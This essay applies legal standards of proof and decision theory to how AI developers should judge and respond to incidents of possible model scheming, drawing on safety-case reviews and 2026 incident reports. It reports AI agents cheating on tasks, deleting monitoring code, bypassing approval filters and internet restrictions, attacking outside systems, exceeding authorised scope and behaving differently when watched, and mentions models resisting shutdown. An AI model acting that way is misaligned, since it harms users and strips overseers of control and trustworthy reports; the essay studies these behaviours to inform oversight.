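In *Winship*, the U.S. Supreme Court began with what a defendant stands to lose. A conviction may take away his liberty and will certainly damage his good name. When a company revokes a model's permission to run commands, the people using the model bear the loss, and the model does too only if it has interests of its own. The restriction may not cover every copy, since the same model can work under supervision for one customer and without it for another.

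The stigma of a misalignment finding falls mostly on people. Customers may distrust the developer and any later model it sells under the same name, and the work of the engineers who trained the model may come under suspicion. The law often protects reputations with a standard of proof lower than the criminal one. In *Addington v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that some jurisdictions require more than a preponderance of the evidence for allegations of fraud, to reduce the risk of mistakenly tarnishing a defendant's reputation.

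Confidentiality may not prevent the stigma. New York's highest court relied partly on the secrecy of juvenile proceedings, and the Supreme Court replied that claims of secrecy are often "more rhetoric than reality". AI companies also have trouble keeping secrets. In a letter to OpenAI, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a *Time* report in which an OpenAI staff member said that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while".

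The power of the state is another reason for caution. The Court said in *Addington* that society imposes almost the entire risk of error on itself in a criminal case. A developer has even more power over a model than a state has over a citizen, because it can read the model's reasoning, rerun it and retrain it. But the criminal standard guards against an accuser who wants a conviction, and a developer investigating its own product usually has more to gain from an acquittal, so a rule that makes misalignment very hard to prove would help the developer, which is already the stronger party. The concern about state power applies again if a government is the accuser. If a regulator orders a company to withdraw a model for scheming, the company could fairly ask for a higher standard than a preponderance of the evidence, since the company and its customers would bear the loss.

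*Winship* also rests partly on public confidence. The Court wanted people going about their ordinary affairs to know that the government could not convict them without the utmost certainty. Nobody has shown that a model needs this reassurance. But the Court also thought that criminal law would lose its moral force if people doubted whether the convicted were guilty. That concern applies to models too, because a public finding that a model schemed is useful only if people can believe it.

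### Who pays for a false finding

A mistaken finding of intent harms users first, because they lose some or all of a tool that was working properly. The developer loses revenue and may also fix the wrong problem. If an unclear instruction caused the incident, the developer could spend months training the model against scheming while the instruction stays in place and causes another incident.

A false accusation may also make it harder for others to warn the public about a dangerous model later. Suppose a company announces that its model tried to escape oversight, and outside researchers then show that the model had misread a file name. People will be less likely to believe the next warning, even if the evidence for it is much better.

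It is harder to say whether a mistaken finding of intent harms the model itself. One argument for caution is that ruling this out would be rash, because nobody has a settled account of which systems can have experiences. Some models act as though they have preferences, for example by objecting to a task or resisting a shutdown. If those preferences matter morally, retraining a harmless model to remove them could wrong it. The opposing argument is that a network trained on human writing would produce sentences about fearing deletion whether or not it felt anything. It is also unclear who the victim would be, because the same network may run as thousands of copies that share no memories.

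A company can include this uncertainty in its threshold without resolving it. In an earlier example, a restriction lost 20 units of work whether or not the model was misaligned, and prevented 100 units of damage if it was, so the threshold was 0.20. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model has interests, and that the restriction would then harm it by 50 units. The expected harm to the model is 5 units, which raises the threshold to 25/100, or 0.25. If the company instead planned to delete the model permanently, harming it by 500 units if it has interests, the expected harm would be 50 units and the threshold 70/100, or 0.70. These figures are invented, and they count harm to a misaligned model as fully as harm to a harmless one. The example suggests that a small chance of interests hardly changes the threshold for mild restrictions but could raise it a lot for irreversible ones.

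Having interests would not by itself entitle a model to a criminal defendant's protections. A dog can suffer, but after it bites someone, officials may order its owner to muzzle it without proving what the dog intended.

### Punishment for the past or protection from the future

The muzzle is a preventive measure, and so is most of what a company does to a model after an incident. The closest legal comparison is therefore the civil commitment in *Addington*, not a criminal trial.

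The Court gave several reasons in *Addington* for not requiring the criminal standard of proof before a commitment, apart from the difficulty of psychiatric diagnosis. The state is not punishing the patient. Doctors, family and friends will have continuing opportunities to notice and correct a mistake. And wrongly releasing a seriously ill person harms him too, because he is still ill. The first reason applies to most restrictions on AI models. The second applies if the company keeps testing the model and lifts the restriction when the evidence changes.

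The Court also reasoned that a preponderance standard was too low because everyone behaves abnormally at times, and a jury might commit someone based on "a few isolated instances of unusual conduct". Investigators should worry about this even more with a model that completes millions of tasks, because some of its records will look sinister by chance.

The comparison with commitment fails in several places:

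- **Correction.** A patient can protest, and his relatives can press for his release. A retrained model may no longer produce the behaviour that would have shown the diagnosis to be wrong. The company can correct such an error only if it keeps a copy of the original model.
- **Benefit to the patient.** A commitment is partly for the patient's own good, since he may receive treatment. Unless a model has interests, restricting it protects only other people.
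- **Diagnosis.** Texas had no interest in confining dangerous people who were not mentally ill. A company has good reason to restrict any dangerous model, whether the danger comes from hidden goals or from bad judgement.
- **Number.** A court commits one person. A company's decision may cover every running copy of a model, so an error in either direction is much larger.

*Winship* is a reason not to lower the standard of proof just because a measure is called preventive. New York had defended the preponderance standard by saying that juvenile proceedings were meant "not to punish, but to save the child". The Supreme Court answered that good intentions and a civil label did not matter when a boy could lose his liberty for years. *Addington* set only a minimum standard for civil commitment, and *Clear but Unconvincing* (2021) cites some American courts that apply the same reasoning and require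 proof beyond reasonable doubt because of the stigma or the loss of liberty. An AI company should likewise judge a measure by its effects, and treat the permanent withdrawal of a model as severe even if it announces the withdrawal as a precaution.

Proving an act can reduce how much else must be proved. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the indefinite commitment of people acquitted of crimes by reason of insanity, even though their insanity had been proved only by a preponderance of the evidence. The Court reasoned that proof beyond reasonable doubt of a criminal act "certainly indicates dangerousness", and noted that each of them would have a hearing within 50 days and a prompt chance of release. Mythos 5 is in a somewhat similar position. Whatever its state of mind, the break-in alone is a good reason to keep it away from live systems until someone has retested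 it.

Criminal courts can impose preventive sanctions on people they expect to offend again. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, explains that the standard of proof for these sanctions is an open question in several legal systems. Some writers favour a low standard because they think it is worse to leave a dangerous person free than to restrain a harmless one. Before choosing any standard, a court has to say exactly what it is predicting. Jellema cites the law professor Christopher Slobogin's four-part definition of risk: the probability that a particular kind of offence will occur, within a set period, if nobody intervenes. For a model, the claim might be that there is a 10 percent chance it will break into an outside system during the next month of hacking tests if the company changes nothing. The claim needs this much detail because simply calling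 the model dangerous is too vague to prove or disprove.

In some legal systems, courts also consider how confident they are in the predicted probability. A company should do the same, and say how many runs its figure comes from.

Courts rarely find out whether their predictions were right, because once a state detains someone, nobody learns whether he would have offended. A company that restricts a model can keep testing an unrestricted copy in a sealed environment and compare the results with its prediction, though the model may behave better than usual if it detects the test.

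### An acquittal is not a safety certificate

Whether a model acted with intent and whether it is safe enough to use are separate questions, and different people should bear the burden of proof for each. Whoever accuses the model of acting with intent should have to prove it. The developer should have to prove that the model is safe enough, because it wants to expose other people to the model and knows the most about it. Similarly, a drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, even if no regulator has proved it poisonous.

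Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose investigators have lost half the records of an incident and can't tell whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. The accuser has then failed to prove intent, and the developer, if it has no other evidence, has also failed to prove that the model is safe.

Even a well-founded acquittal may leave a lot of risk. Suppose investigators think there is a 40 percent chance that a model's action was misaligned, so the accusation fails under the preponderance standard. If the model is misaligned, the chance that it will do serious harm in the coming year is 20 percent. If it only made a mistake, the chance is 5 percent, because it may make the same mistake again. The overall chance of serious harm is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 11 percent. Proof that the action was only a mistake would reduce this to 5 percent, which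 might still be far too high for a model that runs a hospital's computers.

### Arguing that a model is safe

Developers have started to accept the burden of proof on safety, at least in principle. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk of causing harm is acceptably low. Anthropic (2025) wrote something close to one for its summer 2025 models, arguing that they posed no significant risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

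In February 2026 Anthropic prepared a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. The report considered eight ways the model might cause such a catastrophe, including undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of later models and escaping from the company's control, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR examined an unredacted copy and asked more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR agreed with the overall conclusion but found weaknesses in three of the four general claims that supported it.

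| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
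| Limits on its covert reasoning and long-term planning, together with safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |

METR's uncertainty about the third claim weakens the second, because a clean test result is reassuring only if the test would have caught a misaligned model. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance before testing that the model has dangerous hidden goals, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests detect such goals 80 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If the tests detect them only 20 percent of the time, the chance is still about 4 percent.

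METR had reasons to doubt that the tests were so sensitive. Many used artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to recognise. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In its own measurements, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 percent of runs. METR did not treat this as strong evidence of dangerous goals. But it thought that if the assessment had missed these behaviours, the assessment might also have missed others, some of them worse.

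Anthropic had also never said how much or what kind of misbehaviour would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. METR rated this a minor problem, but it seems more serious if we treat the report as a case someone has to prove. Without such a limit, the developer can explain away each new incident as too small to matter, and a reader can't tell what evidence would make the case fail.

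METR agreed with the conclusion partly because of evidence outside the report. It would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence would help most before a company starts using a new model internally, but it doesn't exist yet at that point.

Google DeepMind has tried to avoid having to judge a model's motives by arguing that the model is unable to scheme. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the company's public argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and found new concerns that materially affect how much it covers. It was also unclear from public documents whether the company had relied on the argument when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. An argument from inability will need replacing as models improve, because later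 models may be able to scheme.

Some governments now require reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It proposes that a report should cover a model's means, motive and opportunity. Evidence of motive would include tests that tempt a model to misbehave and records of actual misbehaviour, while evidence of opportunity would include the model's permissions and how the company monitors it. A company that can't determine a model's motive can still reduce the risk by limiting the model's opportunity to misbehave.

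Delaney and colleagues also point out that the two state laws require a developer to describe and follow a plan for managing risk, but set no minimum standard for the plan. This makes the developer's burden of proof on safety much weaker than that of a plaintiff in court, who loses the case if the jury isn't persuaded. The developer may still be free to use the model even if its report persuades nobody.

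### The developer as judge of its own product

For now, the developer usually both writes the safety argument and decides whether it is good enough. Barrett and colleagues warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken such arguments. Even honest employees may find the innocent explanation more convincing after spending a year on a model.

A survey in the Opus 4.6 report shows how this might happen. Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees to rule out one level of dangerous ability. It reported that none of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But at first three had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. It may also have cleared up a misunderstanding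 of the question, but Anthropic didn't describe the process in enough detail for outsiders to tell. A fairer procedure would have questioned the other 11 just as closely.

Developers sometimes rule against themselves. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low, and in September it withdrew its first, milder account of the Mythos 5 incident. These decisions count in the company's favour, but they don't remove the conflict of interest, because the public has no way to count the cases in which a company should have changed its mind and didn't.

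External review helps even when the reviewer has no power to stop a release. After METR sent its comments, Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. But under their agreement, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review. It didn't, and the only redaction was one minor point that METR reworded. METR says it wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. That would be an improvement, because readers can't know whether a company with a veto has used it on a harsher review.

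### METR's proposal for independent investigations

METR went further in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It proposed that companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

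The proposal covers both the mental state behind an incident and its origin in training. Investigators would ask whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of it colluded and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. They would need to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they would remove parts of the training data and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

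This would fill the largest gaps in the Hugging Face inquiry, where Wijk and colleagues could not rerun the main model or study its training. But there are serious objections.

Giving outsiders deep access to an unreleased model and its training data creates a security risk, because the developer has to rely on their computer security as well as their judgement. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, a researcher's AI-written application silently switched off its login check, and attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes that the attackers saw no sensitive data, though some sensitive model output had in principle been exposed. This risk is a good reason to do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but not to rule out outside investigation, because the companies' own security failed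 far more seriously in the incidents under investigation.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a company can't leave a dangerous model running while it waits. METR proposes publishing the basic facts from a narrower inquiry first. The company can also restrict the model in the meantime.

Outside investigators have interests too. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, partly for investigating AI incidents, so METR has a reason to think that incidents need investigating. It also needs developers' cooperation for most of its work, which gives it a reason to be gentle with them. These opposing pressures may not cancel out. Having several organisations investigate, none of them dependent on a single developer, would be safer than relying on METR alone.

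The most damaging objection is that a voluntary investigation isn't really independent. A reader commenting on the Hugging Face inquiry praised its authors but blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. He wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and thought legislation might have to require it. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts, and that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with organisations such as METR.

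So far, politicians have had to ask OpenAI for information. Blumenthal demanded to know whether the company had restricted what the outside investigators could see. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that it had answered his questions without releasing the logs he had requested.

If a developer had to prove its model was safe, it would have a reason to release such records voluntarily, because without them a customer or regulator could treat safety as unproven and decline to use or approve the model. This works only if they are willing to refuse. Investigators trying to prove intent don't have this leverage, because a missing log makes their accusation harder to prove, so they need the legal power to obtain the records.

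## Matching the standard to the response

Once a company knows who has to prove what, it must still decide how much proof each response needs. Some argue that investigators should accept weaker evidence of scheming because a scheming model could do so much harm. Others object that high stakes can't make evidence stronger. Philosophers of science had much the same dispute in the 1950s.

### Whether high stakes should lower the bar

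In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid ethical judgements in their work. His argument has four steps:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
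4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Rudner thought we should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. His argument implies that investigators may accept weaker evidence that an AI model schemed if missing a scheming model would be worse.

Richard Jeffrey rejected the first step in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. For example, a doctor vaccinating a child against polio needs to be much surer that a batch of vaccine is free of live virus than a vet vaccinating a monkey. A scientist who only accepted or rejected that hypothesis would fail one of them, but both could use its probability to decide.

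Rudner had expected this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is that number. Jeffrey answered that being 70 percent confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's own confidence.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) applies a similar view to AI, comparing research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. When the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, he found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted its signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

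Summerfield and colleagues reject the proposal that researchers should adopt a "liberal decision criterion" and count any kind of data as evidence of scheming, so that control measures don't come too late. They argue that people who adjust their reading of the evidence to the importance of the outcome are prone to groupthink and confirmation bias, and that work lacking credibility damages the whole field.

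They are right about how to read evidence. But the proposal is both to treat weak evidence as strong and to take precautions early, and a company can do the second without the first.

Rudner's argument still applies to how long investigators keep testing. They might report 30 percent after a day's work and a very different figure after a month's, and the stakes determine whether the extra month is worthwhile. Summerfield and colleagues accept a version of this argument, since they think the pace of AI progress may sometimes justify an early report with fewer checks.

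### Keeping the probability fixed

Suppose investigators estimate a 10 percent probability that an action was misaligned, and an executive is very worried about missing a misaligned model. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless precaution, she should take the precaution whenever the probability is above 5 percent. She can therefore act on the 10 percent estimate, and the investigators don't need to inflate it to 30 percent to account for her worry.

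If investigators exaggerate the probability, the company counts the stakes twice. Suppose it has set a threshold of 20 percent, which already reflects how bad a miss would be. Investigators who are also worried about a miss report 30 percent when their honest estimate is 10, which multiplies the odds by almost four. If they multiply the odds by that much in every case, the company will act whenever their honest estimate is above about 6 percent, instead of the 20 percent it chose.

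Jellema describes this problem in courts that try to prevent future crimes. Experts often tell the court that someone is "high risk" instead of giving a probability, and courts almost always order some preventive measure when they hear this. But whether a 50 percent risk is high depends on how bad each error would be. The designers of one risk assessment tool, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, made it more likely to overstate risk than to understate it because they considered understatement the worse error. A judge who doesn't know this may adjust for the same concern a second time.

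Jellema also gives the argument that experts should be allowed to weigh the consequences because they may understand them better than the judge does. Investigators may likewise know better than an executive how much damage a model could do. They can report their estimate of the damage separately, next to the probability.

### Six responses and their thresholds

The table applies the threshold formula to six things a company might do after an incident. The losses are invented and expressed in units of the cost of one investigation. Each loss is relative to the best milder response, not to doing nothing. The last column uses judges' average answers from the *Judicature* survey.

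| Response | Loss if it was needless | Loss if the company wrongly held back | Can the company undo it? | Threshold | Nearest legal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate further | 1 (staff time) | 19 (the cause stays unknown) | Yes, it can stop at any point | 5% | Reasonable suspicion, but far below its average |
| Restrict permissions | 10 (slower work) | 40 (repeated damage) | Yes, quickly | 20% | Reasonable suspicion, at the low end |
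| Retrain the model | 40 (wrong remedy, lost evidence) | 40 (the bad goal remains) | Partly, if it keeps the old version | 50% | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Pause training or withhold release | 100 (lost time and revenue) | 300 (harm from a stronger model) | Yes, except for the lost time | 25% | Reasonable suspicion, at the low end |
| State publicly that the model schemed | 90 (lost credibility, wrong lessons) | 30 (a weaker warning) | Hardly, since corrections reach fewer people | 75% | Clear and convincing evidence |
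| Retire the model permanently | 450 (a useful model lost) | 50 (a small remaining risk) | No, if it deletes every copy | 90% | Beyond reasonable doubt |

A response that causes a greater loss when it is needless doesn't always require more proof. In the table, a needless pause causes more than twice the loss of needless retraining, but the pause requires a probability only half as high because it prevents much more harm.

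The threshold for investigating is low because most evidence about motive comes from investigations. American civil courts face a similar difficulty, since a plaintiff may need documents that only the defendant has but can't demand them until the court allows the case to proceed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the claim must be "plausible". It said the claim didn't have to be probable, but there had to be a reasonable expectation of finding evidence for it.

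Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, suggests that "plausible" combines probability with consequences. A 10 percent chance of flu is reason enough to get a flu shot, and a 30 percent chance of rain may justify carrying an umbrella. But nobody should cancel a trip to a best friend's wedding unless the wedding is almost certainly off.

Withholding a public accusation loses only 30 units because the company can still publish everything the model did and say that it doesn't know why. A mistaken accusation loses more, partly because people will be slower to believe the next warning. Even a 75 percent probability that the model acted with intent may not justify an accusation if that figure comes only from the record of similar models.

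Permanent retirement needs the most proof because withdrawing the model and storing a copy would give nearly the same protection. Jellema reports that Slobogin proposed a similar rule, that a state should detain someone as a precaution only if no less intrusive measure would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the only alternative to retirement were leaving the model in full use, and a miss would then lose 1,350 units, the threshold would be 450/1,800, or 25 percent.

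The threshold can be lower when a response is easy to reverse, because a needless response then does less harm. A needless restriction that the company can lift next week might do 10 units of harm. If it had to stay in place for a year and did 160, the threshold would rise from 20 to 80 percent. Jellema makes the same point about preventive detention, where regular reviews reduce the harm of a mistake because the court can correct it fairly soon.

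### Responses that need no finding of intent

Investigating, restricting and pausing are mostly preventive, so what has to be probable is that the harmful behaviour will happen again.

Suppose a misaligned model would repeat an action in 50 percent of similar tasks and a confused one in 40 percent. If investigators think there is a 35 percent chance that the model is misaligned, the chance that it repeats the action is 0.35 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.40, or about 44 percent. Doubling their estimate to 70 percent would raise the chance of repetition only to 47 percent, so a month spent establishing the motive would hardly affect the decision to restrict the model.

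Claude Mythos 5 is a real example of this, because it repeated its behaviour in Anthropic's replays often enough to justify a restriction, regardless of what it believed.

The company does need to know when the behaviour occurs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheats at puzzles and that instructions seldom stop it, but that most of the cheating disappears when it plays against a human. A company could check the model's puzzle solutions more carefully than its games against people, without knowing why it behaves differently. The post also mentions indirect responses that don't depend on a verdict about the model, such as giving the safety team more staff and computing power after an incident.

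### What OpenAI and Anthropic said they had found

The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 followed findings about what models could do or had done. None of the announcements depended on a finding that a model had schemed.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI therefore slowed Astra's release, although nobody had accused the model of wrongdoing. The company said Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

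On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as separate reasons for slower development. *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

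After the attack, OpenAI also stopped work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It later restored a more limited and secure way to run code, and assessed each workload before allowing it to resume. A company can tighten and loosen restrictions like this while people still disagree about the agents' motives.

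By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence about the model's ability. *Path to Astra* (2026) states the company's belief that the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model able to do harm but with no tendency to do it poses a different order of risk, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. But greater ability increases the damage from a mistake or a misaligned action. If the loss from failing to pause rose from 300 units to 3,000, the threshold in the table would fall from 25 percent to about 3 percent.

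Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is a very weak standard, because a company can rule out very little about a powerful new model. Kaplow discusses a similar problem with an older American rule, under which a court dismissed a claim only if it was "beyond doubt" that no set of facts could support it. The Supreme Court abandoned that wording in *Twombly*. OpenAI presumably had a higher level of concern in mind. A low threshold is reasonable for a pause the company can end, but if the company never states a number, outsiders can't check whether it has applied the threshold consistently.

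OpenAI later made two decisions in response to its models' behaviour. In late September, according to the Press Trust of India, it paused other training and tool use by its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Whether a model exceeds its authority through confusion, recklessness or a deliberate choice, OpenAI had good reason to withhold this one, because customers need it to stay within the limits they set.

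Anthropic reported its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It did this before September, when it first reported finding misalignment in the break-ins it had disclosed in July. Both companies chose what to publish, so suspicions about motive that they kept private may also have influenced them.

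### When the remedy depends on intent

Intent matters when the right remedy for a confused model would fail on a misaligned one, as with the approval filter for the model that deleted its monitoring code.

Suppose the filter costs 2 units. Running the model in a tightly sealed environment costs 30 but works in either case. A misaligned model that gets past the filter does 100 units of damage. If p is the probability of misalignment, the expected loss with the filter alone is 2 + 100p. Sealing the environment is better when this exceeds 30, that is, when p is above 28 percent. At 10 percent the filter is better, with an expected loss of 12. At 40 percent its expected loss is 42, and the company should use the sealed environment.

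The model's response when the filter blocks a deletion is also evidence. Confusion becomes more likely if the model asks for approval, and misalignment becomes more likely if it rewrites the command to get past the filter, although Kimi's shortcut shows that a model may bypass a check to avoid extra work. The company should record these responses, because it may learn more from them than from interviewing the model again.

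Whether to retrain the model also depends on the cause. If an ambiguous instruction led to the deletion, the company only has to rewrite the instruction. If the model acted to escape monitoring, the company should also examine other models it trained the same way, because they may have acquired the same goal.

### When to wait for another test

A company can often run another test before deciding. Kaplow analyses this choice for multistage legal proceedings. For decisions about future conduct, such as approving a drug, he says further inquiry is valuable only if it might change the decision. It is most worthwhile when it is cheap and separates harmful from harmless cases well.

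Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is misaligned. As in the table, a needless pause loses 100 units and wrongly carrying on loses 300, including 100 in the next week. Running a week-long test loses 5 units. The test gives a positive result for 80 percent of misaligned models and 10 percent of harmless ones. A positive result would therefore raise the probability of misalignment to 67 percent, and a negative one would lower it to 5 percent. Since the threshold for a pause is 25 percent, the company would pause after a positive result and carry on after a negative one.

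| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Pause now, without the test | 80 |
| Carry on, without the test | 60 |
| Run the test while the model stays in full use | 41 |
| Run the test while the model is under restriction | 31 |

The third figure consists of 12 units for misaligned models that the test misses, 16 for the damage that those it catches do during the week, 8 for needless pauses and 5 for the test. The last figure assumes that a temporary restriction adds 10 units and prevents that week's damage. The company should therefore restrict the model, run the test and then decide whether to pause it.

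Restricting the model during the test matters more when harm comes quickly. If 250 of the 300 units would come in the first week, testing the model in full use would lose 65 units, which is worse than carrying on without a test. Testing it under restriction would lose only 25.

A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. If the probability of misalignment were already 90 percent, a negative result would lower it only to 67 percent, and the company would pause anyway. The same test could still be useful before a public accusation, because 67 percent is below the 75 percent threshold for that response.

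A case with weaker evidence can be a better candidate for investigation. Kaplow compares two patients, one slightly more likely than the other to have a disease but also unusually likely to be harmed by the next test. A doctor may reasonably test only the one less likely to have the disease. Similarly, a company might investigate a mildly suspicious incident that it can replay in an afternoon before a more suspicious one that involved live outside services and would take months to reconstruct.

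Brooks (2023) makes a related argument about preliminary court orders, such as an order suspending a regulation until the court fully reviews it. He thinks that because the court will reconsider the matter later, it should consider which choices a preliminary order leaves open. For an AI company, this favours keeping the original model and the complete records of the incident. Deleting either would save very little and would rule out tests that nobody has thought of yet.

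### An enormous loss and a threshold near zero

The formula seems to break down if the assumed catastrophe is large enough. Suppose a misaligned model might cause a loss of 1,000,000 units and a needless pause loses 100. The threshold for a pause is then about 0.01 percent, so every odd incident would justify stopping work with almost no proof.

But the loss from failing to pause is only the harm that the pause can be expected to prevent, not the whole catastrophe. Even a misaligned model might have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, and a pause might prevent only half of such cases. The expected loss from not pausing is then 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2, or 50 units, and the threshold is 100/150, or 67 percent. With a 1 in 100 chance, the loss is 5,000 units and the threshold is about 2 percent. Anyone who argues for a threshold near zero therefore needs to justify the probability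 of the catastrophe as well as its size.

Pausing can also add a small risk of catastrophe. If a careful company's pause let a careless rival take the lead, and this added a 1 in 20,000 chance of the same catastrophe, a needless pause would lose 150 units instead of 100, and the threshold in the first example would rise from 67 to 75 percent.

This reply doesn't fully remove the difficulty, because nobody can measure such small probabilities well, and the threshold for a pause could be anywhere from 2 to 67 percent. A company in this position should look for a less burdensome response. If a restriction imposed a burden of 10 units and prevented as much harm as the pause, its threshold would be between 0.2 and 17 percent, and the company could justify it on modest evidence under either assumption.

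### Too many alarms

Low thresholds for investigation could overwhelm investigators. *Twombly* arose from a similar fear that weak claims would force defendants into ruinously expensive searches of their records. Suppose 300 incidents a month pass the 5 percent threshold, but a company can investigate only 50. If it takes them in the order they arrive, it will miss serious cases while investigating trivial ones.

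The 5 percent figure is based only on the staff time that an investigation uses. When investigators are fully occupied, each investigation also displaces another. If the displaced one would have been worth 4 units, the total loss from investigating is 5 units instead of 1. An investigation that prevents a loss of 20 units in a misaligned case is then worthwhile only if the probability of misalignment is above 5/20, or 25 percent. The formula therefore already allows for fully occupied investigators, provided that the company counts the value of the work they would otherwise have done.

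Adding a quick screening stage is often better than raising the threshold. Suppose 30 of the 300 incidents are misaligned, and an automated check sends investigators 27 of those and 23 of the 270 mistakes. The investigators then have exactly 50 cases, more than half of them misaligned. The check misses three misaligned incidents, so the company should still apply light restrictions to incidents that nobody investigates.

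Restrictions can also cause fatigue. If a filter asks users to approve every deletion, they may start approving requests without reading them. The company should count this as a drawback of the filter and apply it only to commands that could do serious damage.

### Choosing the costs to fit the answer

The hardest objection to answer is that a developer can choose whatever losses produce the threshold it wants. A company that doesn't want to pause a profitable model can say that a needless pause would lose 900 units instead of 100, which raises the threshold from 25 to 75 percent.

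Honest people also disagree widely about such values. Jellema describes a study by Scurich and John on restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient considered one needless use of restraints as bad as 141 failures to use them when necessary, while the median doctor considered one such failure as bad as seven needless uses. These answers imply thresholds for using restraints of about 99 and 12.5 percent. Developers and the public may be similarly divided, because a needless pause costs the developer revenue, while other people suffer much of the harm from a dangerous model.

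Jellema concludes that surveys can't settle the values. He proposes starting with a reasonable judgment of how bad each error is, calculating the threshold, and revising the judgment if the result seems unreasonable. In his example, a court may detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years. He first assumes that failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, which gives a threshold of about 10 percent. This seems far too low to him, and he notices that the writer who suggested the ratio was comparing a murder with three days in hospital. When he makes the two errors almost equally bad, the threshold rises to about 52 percent.

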